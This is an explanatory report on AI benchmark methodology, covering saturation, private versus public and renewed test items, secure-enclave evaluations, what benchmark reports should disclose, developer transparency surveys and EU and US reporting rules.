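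*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) examined whether private tests stay useful for longer than public ones, as they might if secrecy keeps developers from tuning their models to them. Across 60 text benchmarks, it found no significant difference, and it advises benchmark creators not to rely on private test sets alone to prevent saturation.

Their measure of saturation compares the best model's score, $s_1$, with the fifth best, $s_5$:

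$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}.$$

$SE$ is the standard error of the difference. When the top five are close together relative to the noise, $R$ is small and the index $S$ is near 1. The researchers call a benchmark highly saturated if $S$ is at least 0.7, as it was for 29 of the 60.

The number depends heavily on an unusual way of calculating the standard error. To stop huge benchmarks from dominating the analysis, Akhtar and colleagues treat a benchmark with $n$ items as if it had only $\sqrt n$. Suppose that a test has 1,000 items and that the best and fifth-best models score 90% and 86%. Their method gives an index of 0.79, which counts as high saturation, while the ordinary standard error gives 0.0005, which falls in the lowest category. They found that the two methods rank the benchmarks similarly, with a correlation of 0.92, but put only 18% of them in the same category.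 The finding that nearly half are saturated is therefore much less reliable than the ranking.

The comparison between public and private tests is weaker still, because it involves 56 public benchmarks and only four private ones. Suppose one simply counts the saturated benchmarks. If secrecy made no difference, the probability that none of the four private ones would be among the 29 saturated ones is

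$$\binom{31}{4} \Big/ \binom{60}{4} \approx 0.065.$$

So even a perfect record for the private tests would have missed the usual 5% threshold. The researchers compared the index itself, which carries more information than a count, but four cases are still too few to rule out a large benefit. Also, no one assigned benchmarks to be public or private at random, and owners may hide the tests they expect developers to target most.

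Saturation is also a poor measure of whether secrecy works. A private test becomes saturated when the best models have really learned to do everything on it, which is not a failure of the test. A contaminated public test may still separate models if some of them memorised more of it than others. The study gives a reason not to expect secrecy to prevent saturation indefinitely, but it provides little evidence on whether scores on private tests better reflect what models can do.

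Of the other features the researchers examined, age and size were the most consistently related to saturation. The share of saturated benchmarks rises from 43% among those under two years old to 55% among those over five, but this trend isn't statistically significant. Larger tests are less saturated, partly because the formula uses the standard error, which shrinks as items are added.

### Publishing half

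One compromise is to publish part of the test and keep the rest private. FACTS Grounding, which tests whether a model's answers stick to a document it has been given, publishes half of its items. Outsiders can read those items and rerun the test on them, while the owner runs the other half. If a model does much better on the public half, it may have been trained on those items.

Suppose each half has 400 items and a model scores 85% on the public half and 78% on the private one. The 7-point gap has a 95% confidence interval of about ±5.4 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. A 3-point gap could easily be due to chance. One half might also be harder than the other, so the owner should assign items to the halves at random and check whether other models show the same gap.

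A split test makes half of its items public, and comparing scores on the two halves can miss two problems. If the private half leaks too, both scores rise and the gap between them disappears. The same happens if a developer trains on thousands of exercises in the same style. Cruz and Aji raise this second problem, arguing that the public half shows everyone what to imitate.

### Releasing and renewing items

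A test's owner can also keep the items secret until testing is finished and then publish them. Outsiders can then check the old results, while new models are tested on new items. LiveBench draws questions from recent news articles and research papers, updates them regularly, and doesn't release the newest ones immediately.

The safest new items are those whose answers don't exist when the developer finishes the model. In one Kaggle competition, teams predicted the functions of proteins that no laboratory had yet determined, and the organisers scored the predictions months later. In another, the organisers froze the submitted models for three months and then tested them on software problems that arose during that time. Questions from last week's news are less secure, because a model with web access might find the answers, and an old source may contain a similar question.

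Renewal makes it harder to compare results over time. If one model scores 70% in March and another scores 75% in June, the second may be better or the June questions may be easier. The owner can check by running the March model on the June questions, if that model is still available. Each renewal also costs money, and many subjects have no steady supply of new problems. Outsiders see the questions only after the test has been used, so a faulty question may affect a purchase or a headline before they can object.

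Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest releasing test items in a form that models can answer but can't learn from. Before a language model answers a question, it converts the words into large tables of numbers. They would publish some of these numbers instead of the words. A model could answer from the numbers, but they wouldn't include the text that ordinary training requires. Other models would need the numbers translated into their own internal format, so a low score could reflect a bad translation. Human readers couldn't check the questions. It's also unclear what would stop someone from giving the original model the numbers and asking it to repeat the question. The method would have to withstand that attack before a benchmark's owner could rely on it.

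### A sealed exam

Cruz and Aji propose an occasional exam for language models, inspired by the International Mathematical Olympiad. The organisers would announce the rules in advance, including the permitted tools and the length of answers, but not the types of task. They would collect tasks from outside contributors, who couldn't enter models in the same round. They would seal the tasks and publish a digital fingerprint of the sealed file, so that anyone could later confirm it hadn't changed.

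Developers would have to submit their final models before seeing any task. The organisers would run all the models with the same harness and publish the scores, then the tasks and the code. A developer could still try 27 versions internally, but it couldn't use their scores on this test to choose which one to submit.

Each exam would lose most of its value as a secret test once it was over. Its results would also depend heavily on a few tasks. If the committee happened to choose three coding tasks and no translation, models that are good at coding would win, and the ranking might change the next year. Cruz and Aji acknowledge this and recommend reporting the results for each task separately. They also want separate rankings for models that the organisers run themselves and models that stay on the developers' computers, because the organisers can't verify what happens there. Nobody has yet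 held such an exam, so it is unclear whether enough people would write good tasks for it.

### Tests in which neither side sees the other's secrets

Developers don't want to hand over a valuable model, and evaluators don't want to hand over a secret test. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, try to satisfy both with a *secure enclave*. This is a protected environment on a specially built chip, which encrypts the contents of memory so that even the owner of the computer can't read them. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

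1. The developer or the evaluator starts an enclave, usually on a cloud company's computers.
2. The enclave issues a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Both sides compare it with the software they agreed on.
3. The developer sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted.
4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out trade secrets, but an automatic check must confirm that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
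5. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the two sides agreed should get them, and shuts down.

The team tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a Google model, and hazardous prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. No model had processed these prompts before. Staff at AVERI, an organisation that audits AI systems, decrypted the answers and graded them. The test went considerably further than a 2024 trial, which used GPT-2, an already public model, and five rows of test data.

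The evaluators still had to trust Google a great deal. Google had built the model, it owned the cloud computers, and its services signed and verified the enclave's report of what software it was running. The team also couldn't rewrite all of the model's code with open components, so some of it wasn't inspected. An enclave on another company's computers, with fully inspectable code, would give stronger protection. The evaluators would then have to trust mainly that the chip's manufacturer and the cloud company weren't colluding.

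Enclaves solve a problem between evaluators and developers, but they don't help readers judge whether the questions are good, because the questions remain secret. Enclaves also require legal agreements and code reviews, which Trask and colleagues consider a bigger obstacle than the extra computing.

### Choosing how much to hide

Scientific comparisons need test items that other people can read, criticise and reuse. Researchers who train their own models can use public tests quite safely, since they control the training data and can remove the items. For comparisons between finished commercial models, the best choice is to keep the items secret until the developers can no longer change the models being tested, then publish the items soon afterwards. A permanently private leaderboard can support a rough ranking but is a poor basis for a scientific claim about what a model can do. Sculley and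 colleagues would prioritise protection from leaks over reproducibility when the two conflict. Delayed release avoids much of the conflict, although nobody can later repeat the test with items that are still secret.

Procurement is easier because the buyer doesn't have to convince the public. A law firm can use public benchmarks to draw up a shortlist and then test the candidates on its own past work. It can keep this test private and still read every item to judge whether the test fits the job. The firm should remove clients' details, get a promise that the suppliers won't log the questions, and replace some of the items before testing a model's next version. Its own small test will usually be a better guide than a supplier's score on a private benchmark that the firm can't inspect.

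Tests of hazardous capabilities justify the most secrecy, and the most dangerous items should probably never become public. Leaks can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. A model that has seen the questions may appear more knowledgeable than it is, or it may have learned to refuse those exact requests while still answering reworded ones. People independent of the developer should therefore write the items, and other experts with permission to see the items should check their quality. An enclave would suit these tests well, once it requires less trust in the developer.

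## What should a report of a benchmark result disclose?

A report of a benchmark result should disclose whatever readers need to check the claim that the result is used to support. Checking that a model correctly answered 76% of certain questions takes less information than checking that it understands contracts, so a more ambitious claim needs a fuller report. A developer may have good reasons to keep the questions secret, but then it has to offer other evidence that the questions are sound.

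### What each claim requires

Besides the share of items the model solved, a report should disclose the exact version of the model, whose computers it ran on, and the full set-up. The set-up includes the harness, the prompt, any scaffold or tools, the temperature, the limits on tokens and time, and the treatment of failed requests. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites MMLU scores of 63.7% and 48.8% for the same model, LLaMA 65B, from evaluators who used different harnesses.

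The scoring rule matters just as much. *Perplexity*, for example, measures how badly a model predicts a text. The formula is

$$e^{L/N},$$

where $L$ is the total prediction error and $N$ is the length of the text. Some programs count the length in tokens and others in words. As a result, Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 by one count and 8.79 by the other, even though $L$ is the same. The developer should also state how many items the model attempted, how the benchmark's creators checked the answer key, and how many errors they found.

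If the claim extends to similar items, readers need to know where the items came from, how the creators selected them, and which ones share a source text or a template. They also need the results of any contamination checks. A statement that the developer checked for contamination is much less useful than a score on newly written items of the same kind. Some benchmarks contain a *canary string*, a unique sequence of characters that developers can search for in their training data. Benchmark creators can't enforce this search, as Reuel and colleagues note in BetterBench, so the developer should state whether it searched.

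The developer should also disclose how many models, prompts and scaffolds it tried on the benchmark, since the best of many attempts tends to score too high. It should give the number of runs too, but the spread between runs leaves out most of the uncertainty. Let $p_i$ be the chance that the model solves item $i$ on a single run. With $n$ independent items and $k$ runs, the variance of the average score, as an estimate for similar items, is

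$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}}{k}\right).$$

More runs reduce only the second term. Suppose a model averages 76% on 300 items, and $p_i(1-p_i)$ averages 0.03. Scores from separate runs then have a standard deviation of 1 point. But the 95% interval is ±4.8 points with one run, ±4.5 with five, and still ±4.4 with a thousand.

A report that makes a claim about a named capability should define the capability, list what it excludes, and give reasons to think the items measure it. Bean and colleagues use GSM8K to show how other skills can interfere with the measurement. Its problems require arithmetic as well as reasoning, and its creators gave their own model a calculator. An evaluator who doesn't provide one may get a lower score for a model that reasons equally well. Bean and colleagues suggest letting models answer with a mathematical expression for the scoring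 software to evaluate. They also want benchmark creators to analyse the models' errors, because most errors on a reasoning benchmark should be failures of reasoning.

A developer that makes a claim about practical use should report any evidence that the scores have predicted results in practice, or say that it has none.

*Item-level outputs*, meaning the model's answer and mark for every item, let outsiders check many of these things. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM and compared each answer with the official record. On a synthetic reasoning test, the official answers from the model Pythia were blank and had scored zero. The rerun produced real answers but a low score, so a table of averages would have shown little difference. On EntityMatching, the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows. The official instructions therefore selected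 different items in the rerun, so publishing the code was not enough to identify the items.

Funding and access affect how far readers should trust a benchmark result. The developer should disclose who paid for the benchmark, who wrote it, who had seen the questions or answers before the test, and whether anyone could block publication of the results. Many of FrontierMath's contributors lacked this information.

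### Checklists, cards and a shared format

Several groups have turned such requirements into checklists and forms. The checklist by Bean and colleagues and the BetterBench criteria are mainly for people who create benchmarks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is for developers who report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short summary of all the evaluations of one model.

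The EvalEval Coalition, a network of researchers who study AI evaluation, has built two related tools. Every Eval Ever is a shared format for storing results in machine-readable files. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a website that combines those files with benchmark descriptions and flags missing information.

| Tool | Main contents | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|
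| Checklist by Bean and colleagues | Construct, choice of items, contamination, statistics, error analysis | Model version, harness, funding |
| BetterBench | Purpose, code, data, script to replicate results, maintenance | Private benchmarks; whether the items measure the construct |
| STREAM | Threat, example item, grading, model version, uncertainty, human comparison | Contamination |
| EvalCards | Languages, metrics, prompting, outside risk assessments | Choice of items, contamination, uncertainty |
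| Every Eval Ever | Evaluator, model, settings, metric, uncertainty, optional item-level outputs | What the benchmark is meant to measure |
| Evaluation Cards | Benchmark descriptions, results, warnings about gaps | Quality of the information provided |

STREAM is the most demanding for a developer. It has 28 criteria, which its creators refined with 23 outside experts. The model report has to include the required information even if the benchmark's paper already contains it. The developer should also state which scores would indicate that the model has or lacks a dangerous capability, and whether it chose those thresholds before the test. This makes it harder to decide afterwards that a worrying score was acceptable. If some details are too dangerous to publish, the developer can show them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and publish that party's statement about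 them.

EvalCards are easier to fill in, but two of the three published examples could mislead readers about prompting. When Dhar and colleagues couldn't find out how the developer had prompted the model, they put the score in a column called "alternative prompting". A reader of the card for Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 might therefore think that Google had used a special method for all 13 capability scores, when the method was unknown. Every Eval Ever avoids this by recording that a setting is missing, but evaluators can still leave settings out. In the collection's 31 reporting formats, an average of only 23% of results include the temperature.

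Evaluation Cards flag any two scores for the same model and measure that differ by more than 5%, whatever the size of the benchmark. On a 30-question test, a difference of two answers exceeds that threshold but could easily be due to chance. On MMLU's 14,042 questions, a 4-point gap would probably mean that the set-ups differed, but Evaluation Cards wouldn't flag it. A threshold based on the standard error would work better.

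There is little evidence that any of these tools help readers draw better conclusions. To check STREAM's wording, its creators had five people score two model reports with an earlier draft. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) then applied STREAM to three more. These exercises test whether people can use STREAM to grade a report, not whether the report improves anyone's judgment. Reuel, Chim and colleagues interviewed people who liked Evaluation Cards, and one said the cards saved a huge amount of time, but systematic usability tests are still only planned. Dhar and colleagues say their format has yet to be shown to be useful, and they suggest testing whether readers can recognise unsupported claims. A simple experiment would give some readers a bare score and others a completed form, then ask both groups which conclusions follow.

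### A disclosure sheet for an invented benchmark

Suppose a housing charity creates LeaseRead, a benchmark of 300 questions about English tenancy agreements. One question describes a tenant who wants to leave two months early and asks what she would owe under her agreement. The charity tests a new model and fills in the following sheet. The entries are the same whether or not the charity publishes the questions.

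| Entry | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Construct | Working out what a residential tenancy agreement requires in a described situation |
| Excluded | Commercial leases, Scottish law, whether a term is enforceable, giving advice |
| Items | Five questions on each of 60 agreements |
| Selection | Random draw from 2,400 agreements that the charity received in 2025 |
| Answer key | Written by one lawyer; a second lawyer, who hadn't seen it, disagreed on 27 questions, of which the charity rewrote 18 and replaced 9 |
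| Scoring | A named language model compares each answer with the key; it agreed with a lawyer on 96 of 100 answers |
| Model | Exact version and test date; run on the developer's computers |
| Set-up | Named harness and version, full prompt, no tools, temperature 1, limit of 16,000 tokens |
| Runs | Five; 4 of the 1,500 requests failed, and all 4 succeeded when repeated |
| Variants | One model and two prompts; the charity chose the prompt using 40 separate practice questions |
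| Score | 76%, with a 95% interval of ±5.3 points |
| Comparisons | Last year's model, 64%; five housing advisers, 84% on 60 questions each |
| Funding and access | A legal foundation paid; no developer saw the questions before the benchmark's first use |
| Evidence from practice | None |

The interval would be ±4.5 points if the questions were independent, as in the calculation above. It is wider because the sheet assumes a correlation of 0.1 between answers about the same agreement.

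The remaining entries depend on whether the questions are public.

| Entry | Public version | Private version |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | All 300, online since March | 15 randomly chosen samples, which the charity has since replaced |
| Item-level outputs | Every answer and mark | Marks under code numbers, with answers only for the samples |
| Item statistics | Anyone can calculate them | Topic, length and the share of ten models that succeeded, for every item |
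| Independent check | Anyone can do one | Two outside lawyers read 60 random items and found 3 wrong answers in the key |
| Contamination | The model's training data run to May; it scored 73% on 100 new questions | The charity never published the questions, and the developer promised not to store them |
| Comparable public benchmark | Not needed | 79% on an open set of questions about consumer contracts |

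The samples show what the questions are like, but they are weak evidence that the rest are sound. Even if outsiders find no errors in any of the 15, up to about 18% of the questions could be faulty, because

$$0.82^{15} \approx 0.05.$$

The auditors' larger sample is more informative. Finding 3 errors in 60 items suggests that 5% of the answer key is wrong, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 13%. Item statistics can point to further errors, so someone should check the answer to any item that weak models get right and strong models get wrong. The samples can't prove that the charity drew the agreements at random, but it can also ask the auditors to confirm this.

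*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out, for each kind of validity, what a study does and doesn't allow researchers to conclude. It covers experiments in which people use AI systems, but LeaseRead's sheet could still end with a similar table.

| Conclusion | Public version | Private version |
|---|---|---|
| The model got about 76% of these questions right in this set-up | Yes, and anyone can check | Yes, if one trusts the charity and the auditors, apart from errors in the key |
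| It would score about 76% on the charity's other agreements | Only tentatively, because it may have trained on the questions | Yes, within the stated interval, if the questions haven't leaked |
| It is better than last year's model at this task | Not established | Yes, if the questions haven't leaked |
| It tends to misread a particular kind of clause | Yes, if the published answers show this | Not from the sheet alone |
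| It is good at legal reasoning in general | No | No |
| Tenants can rely on its advice | No | No |

Last year's model finished training before the charity published the questions, so only the new model could have learned the answers. The new model scored 3 points lower on the new questions, but there were only 100 of them, so the margin of error on that difference is about ±11 points. Training on the old questions could therefore account for its whole 12-point lead. The charity could find out by giving both models a larger set of new questions.

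The private version is better for comparing the two models, and the public version for finding errors and understanding the model's mistakes. Neither supports a claim about legal reasoning in general, because the benchmark contains only tenancy agreements. Disclosure makes this limit easy to see but doesn't remove it.

### Reporting on accessible benchmarks as well

A benchmark is *accessible* if anyone can obtain its items, answer key and harness and run it at a reasonable cost. Developers should normally report at least one score on an accessible benchmark, even if they also have a better private test. Readers can compare the 76% on the private version of LeaseRead only with scores that the charity has chosen to publish, but they can compare the 79% on consumer contracts with the score of any model that somebody is willing to test.

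Other people can also repeat the test. Reuel, Chim and colleagues found 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model. In 94 of them, the scores differed by more than 5%. Some of those differences may be noise or reflect legitimate choices about the set-up, but a reader who saw only one score would have had no reason to question it. Outsiders can also read the items and find errors, as they did with GSM8K and SWE-Bench Pro.

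Extra tests on question-and-answer benchmarks usually cost little compared with developing a model. Five runs of 300 questions at 8,000 tokens each use 12 million tokens, or $180 at a price of $15 per million. Benchmarks for agents can cost far more. In that case, a developer could run a random sample of the tasks, provided that it reports how it chose them and accepts a wider interval.

Sharing results also saves other people money. Batzner and colleagues conservatively estimate that reproducing the runs in their collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, excluding the extra costs of agents and repeated runs. If a developer publishes its item-level outputs, outsiders can re-mark the answers or study the errors without running the model. The developer should also report what the run cost, since two systems with the same score may differ in price. On CocoaBench, for example, the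 agent scaffolds Codex and OpenClaw reached the same accuracy with GPT-5.4, but Codex was cheaper and faster.

Saturation is a stronger objection, because well-known public benchmarks may no longer separate the best models. A score of 98% on such a test is poor evidence that a model is better than a rival with 97%. But the test can still help reveal a faulty set-up. If a developer reports 98% and an outsider gets 70% with the same model, one of them has probably made a mistake, and they can compare answers to find it. To compare leading models, developers should also report results on a newer accessible benchmark where scores still have room to rise.

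Contamination is the most serious objection to making a test public, since a high score may partly reflect memorised answers. It is less likely to explain a low score, because having seen the answers would normally help. Outsiders can also find a broken harness or a wrong answer key whether or not the model trained on the items. But contamination can change which of two models scores higher, so when the ranking matters, a public test should supplement a private or newly written one.

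Developers may also choose the public benchmarks on which their models score well. Reuel and colleagues pointed out in BetterBench that nobody required developers to explain their choices. A developer could address this by naming the benchmarks before testing the model and then publishing every score.

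## How much do developers disclose, and what do rules require?

AI developers publish many benchmark scores but rarely enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. In a December 2025 comparison of 13 companies, 12 had reported how capable their main model was, but only two had released the code and prompts behind the results. Laws in Europe and the United States now require some developers to report on their evaluations. Those reports go mainly to regulators or cover only the most serious risks, and none of the laws discussed below requires developers to publish their test items.

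### Thirteen companies compared

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard that academic researchers have produced since 2023, compares how much AI developers disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on 100 yes-or-no questions about its flagship model as of May 2025. Most questions cover topics such as training data, energy use and customers, but several cover evaluations.

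| What the company disclosed | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability evaluations, at release | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating them | 2 |
| Overlap between training data and test items | 0 |
| Results of risk evaluations, at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating them | 1 |
| Outside parties hired to evaluate risks | 5 |

Only AI21 Labs and IBM released code and prompts for their capability evaluations. Earlier editions of the index had no clear standard for whether an evaluation was reproducible, so the researchers required both. A company can meet this standard even if nobody has rerun its code and got the same score. A company that doesn't release both fails, even if outsiders can test its model on public benchmarks with their own prompts.

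The zero for overlap matters more, because outsiders can't make up for it without access to the training data.

In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average company scored 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, many of the others became stricter, and the group of companies changed, so the drop doesn't show that companies became more secretive. Participation is a somewhat better sign of whether they did. The index reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit information about themselves, compared with 74% the year before. All seven that agreed were among the 14 that took part in 2024, so half of the earlier participants did not submit a report again.

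For the other six companies, the researchers and an AI agent both searched public documents. The agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 8 to 17 questions per company, so there may be other disclosures that neither found. But all 13 companies had a chance to correct their scores, and a few oversights could not explain the gap between 12 and two.

### What system cards contain

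A *system card* is a developer's description of a model and the tests the developer has run. A card can draw evidence from several kinds of sources. For example, in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic cites its internal set of cyber evaluations, names four cyber tests and refers to outside testing by METR.

Benchmark names alone don't show how many of a card's scores come from public items, because one benchmark can have both public and private items. A sensible rule is to count a score as public only if anyone can get the items, answer key and scoring code behind it. Other scores count as third-party private if an outside organisation controls the items, and as internal if the developer does. By this rule, GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games is a public score, but GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% on the benchmark's unpublished games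 is third-party private.

Some developers keep the details of their methods in a separate document. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) gives a table of results and refers readers to another page for the methodology. According to the methodology notes in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, the model had one attempt at each question unless otherwise stated and ran with default sampling settings, and Google averaged several trials on smaller benchmarks. Google took most of the competitors' scores from their own reports.

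Disclosing this is helpful, but the scores in one row may still come from different set-ups, so a lead of two or three points may not reflect a difference between the models.

A card can also make later changes easy to trace. Anthropic (2025) published a dated list of corrections to its Claude Opus 4.5 card, including one to a wrong figure number in a caption. That is better practice than changing results in a launch post without explanation, as OpenAI reportedly did with Astra.

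Developers also report different benchmarks, which makes it hard to compare companies. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, found that the Indian company Sarvam AI reports 90.6% on MMLU and 98.6% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The four leading foreign models in the survey had no reported scores on either test. On GPQA Diamond, which both groups report, Sarvam's best model scored 78.7% and the best foreign model scored 94.1%. Readers could not have seen that gap from Sarvam's MMLU and MATH-500 scores alone.

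### Twelve benchmark papers

The papers that introduce benchmarks also leave out details. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began the audit reported in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* after finding two scores for the same model on SWE-bench Verified, about ten points apart. After an afternoon with both reports, they still couldn't tell which score to cite.

They then examined eight papers introducing agent benchmarks and four introducing older tests, including GSM8K and MMLU. They scored each paper on five kinds of information, giving 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none. A paper's overall score is the average over the kinds that apply to it.

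| Information | Agent benchmarks, mean | Older benchmarks, mean |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness, including tools and environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Counts of each kind of failure | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers got full marks for the harness, mostly because none identified the exact environment the agent worked in. Benchmark creators often distribute this environment as a *container image*, a packaged copy of the necessary software. A *digest*, a fingerprint calculated from the image's contents, would identify the image permanently, whereas maintainers can later move a label such as "latest" to a different image.

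The audit is a small pilot with a new scoring scheme, and one person scored each paper once. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi acknowledge these limits and don't claim that the averages describe the whole field. The scoring for cost is also inconsistent. The paper for MBPP, an older coding benchmark, got full marks because it reports the computing used for training. The SWE-bench paper also reports training time, but it got zero because it omits the cost of running the models on the test.

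For two agent benchmarks, OSWorld and MLE-bench, the auditor read only the abstract and the code repository because a web version of the paper had failed to load. This undermines the finding that no agent paper reports cost. The full MLE-bench paper reports that one of its agents used about 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens for one pass through 75 competitions. Giving MLE-bench full marks for cost and MBPP none would change the two averages to 0.40 and 0.59 and reduce the gap between them from 0.28 to 0.19.

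Most of the gap comes from cost and from the exact version or subset of the benchmark. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi partly attribute it to the harness category, which applies only to agents. Their own table contradicts this, because the agent papers' average would be slightly lower without that category, at 0.36.

Every zero in the audit reflected missing information, not a false statement. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi therefore recommend that the harness automatically write a file at the end of each run with the version, settings, tokens and failures. Leaderboard operators could ask for this file with every submission. It would save researchers from reconstructing the details months later, but it wouldn't help readers when a developer chooses to keep them secret.

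### Why developers hold back

Developers often cite security as a reason for limited disclosure, and they may also withhold test items to prevent contamination. Other reasons have more to do with business. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability scores help sell a model, whereas published risks could help someone who sues the company. This fits the index, in which 12 companies reported capability results but only four reported risk results. Copyright lawsuits also discourage companies from describing their training data, which a report on its overlap with test items would partly reveal.

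Preparing a report also takes time, and one company declined to take part in the index because its staff were too busy. Another argued that this kind of transparency wasn't appropriate for companies that sell mainly to businesses. That argument is hard to accept because the three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses.

IBM scored 95 out of 100, which shows that a commercial developer can disclose extensively. But IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million, and a company that has spent far more on a leading model may have more to lose by describing how it built it.

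The prompts and code for running a public benchmark reveal very little about how to build a model. Competitors already have the questions and could write a harness themselves. Commercial secrecy is a better reason to withhold an internal test set, which may have cost a lot to write and may show what the company is trying to improve. Even then, the company can describe the set without publishing it.

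Missing benchmark results are a particular problem when public money is involved. Of the 12 organisations whose models India's government supports, Agarwal and Jain found that only Sarvam AI had published benchmark results in several fields. Most of the others had published no standard results in the fields the survey covered, so outsiders can't tell whether their models are weak, untested or just undocumented. Agarwal and Jain suggest that governments consider disclosure when they assess the projects they fund. Funders can require it as a condition of the grant.

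### What the rules cover

The EU's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act all touch on evaluation reports. Two documents without the force of law, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and draft guidance from NIST, go into more detail about testing.

| Rule | Who must report | What they report | Who sees it | Are test items included? |
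|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex XI | Developers of models with "systemic risk" | Evaluation methods, criteria, metrics and results | EU and national authorities, on request | A description of testing data |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with such models | Tasks, scoring, set-up and results of risk evaluations | The EU's AI Office; sometimes a public summary | At least five random samples per evaluation |
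| NIST draft guidance | Nobody, as it is voluntary | How they chose, ran and analysed a benchmark | Whoever the evaluator chooses | Not required |
| California's act | Large developers of frontier models | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and results | The public | No |
| New York's act, from 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Broadly the same as in California | The public | No |

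The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must describe its evaluation strategies and results in detail, whether they are based on public tests or on other methods. A developer may therefore rely entirely on internal datasets if it describes how it used them.

Annex XI also covers general-purpose models below that level, except free and open-source ones. Developers of the covered models must describe the data they used for training, testing and validation, including its sources and the number of data points. The annex doesn't specify whether testing data includes benchmarks written by others. The Act entitles companies that build products on a model to separate documents, but their required contents don't include evaluation results, so a law firm choosing a model may see less than the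 regulator does.

The Code of Practice comes closest to addressing validity. The European Commission received the final version in July 2025, and developers can sign it as a way of showing that they comply with the Act. Its chapter on safety requires evaluations to have three qualities:

- *Internal validity* means that the result is correct for the test setting. A broken answer key or leaked items would undermine it.
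- *External validity* means that the result is a suitable guide to how the model behaves outside the test.
- *Reproducibility* means that others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

These overlap with construct validity but don't replace it. A multiple-choice virology exam with a perfect answer key and reproducible scores may still measure recall of facts when the developer's claim is about practical laboratory skill. The requirement for external validity gives a regulator grounds to ask for evidence that the scores reflect that skill, but the developer would still have to define the skill before anyone could judge the evidence.

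The Code also has signatories give the AI Office at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a share $q$ of the items is faulty, the chance that five independent samples include at least one of them is

$$1 - (1-q)^5.$$

The chance that five randomly chosen sample items include at least one faulty item is 83% if 30% of the benchmark's items are faulty, as in SWE-Bench Pro, but only 23% if 5% are. The officials would also have to recognise the fault, which might be in an answer key or test that the samples don't show. They can ask for more samples, and probably should when the benchmark tests for a dangerous capability.

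The public gets much less, because signatories publish summaries of their reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. On Wan and colleagues' index, companies that had signed the Code scored slightly higher than the others. This doesn't show that the Code made them more open, because companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

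NIST's January 2026 draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, advises evaluators to decide what they want to measure before they choose a benchmark, estimate the uncertainty in their results, and limit their claims to what the evidence supports. The draft covers everyday benchmark scores better than the laws do, but evaluators can ignore it without penalty.

California's act has been in force since January 2026. Its evaluation rules apply to companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and have used more than $10^{26}$ operations to train a model. When these companies release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1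 billion in damage. Companies may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security if published, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why.

In June 2025, the New York legislature passed a bill with a stronger rule on testing, which would have required developers to keep records of their safety tests detailed enough for a third party to repeat them. Even that rule would not have required developers to publish a dataset. Later amendments brought the act much closer to California's.

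Neither state's act covers most of the scores in a launch announcement. A company that reports 92% on an internal set of 200 coding tasks isn't making a claim about catastrophic risk, so these acts don't require it to disclose anything more about the tasks. The EU's rules may require it to describe the evaluation, but only to the authorities. Consumer law prohibits false advertising, but a true score on an unsuitable test would be hard to challenge.

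### Enforcement so far

These duties are too new to have much of an enforcement record. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't fine developers for breaking them until August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers whose models were on sale before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. In California, only the attorney general can bring a case, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation.

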